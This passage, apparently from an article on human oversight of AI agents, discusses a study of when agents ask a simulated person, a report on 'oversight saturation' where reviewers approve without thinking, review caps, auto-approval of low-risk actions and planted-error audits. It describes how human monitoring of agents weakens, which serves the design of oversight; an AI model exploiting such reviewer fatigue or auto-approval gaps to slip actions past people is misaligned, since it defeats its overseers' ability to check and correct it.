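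*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests rules of this kind on AI agents that choose the cheapest supplier able to deliver by a deadline they don't know. The agents can search documents for the deadline, continue with other work, or ask a simulated person, who in some conditions is only partly available. The policies being compared determine when each agent asks and which question gets an answer. The simulated person always gives the correct deadline and, unlike a real person, never misreads a question, loses track of which agent is asking or gets tired. The experiment therefore tests the scheduling but leaves out most of what the aircraft studies measured.

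*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can review. It describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve without thinking. This is again an argument based on earlier research, and the report doesn't measure how many requests it takes.

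Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. With six-minute reviews and the 70% ceiling on utilization, the maximum would be seven an hour. They also suggest letting software approve low-risk, reversible actions so people can concentrate on the rest. If 80% of the runs in the six-agent example were low-risk and needed only the one minute for a new instruction, the average interaction time would drop to two minutes and fan-out would rise to 16. Someone who reads a fifth of everything would have the same fan-out, but here the unchecked mistakes are in the work where they do least harm. This works only if the software can recognize a risky run, which may be difficult when the risk comes from a misunderstanding.

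A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals become more common both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. As with rare failures in aircraft simulators, it is hard to get enough data. If one review in 20 contains a planted error, someone doing seven reviews an hour would see one roughly every three hours. Estimating the detection rate fairly precisely would require about 290 planted errors, which would take about 20 weeks of full-time reviewing. By then, the agents would probably have changed. Planting errors more often would give an answer sooner but would also teach reviewers to expect them.
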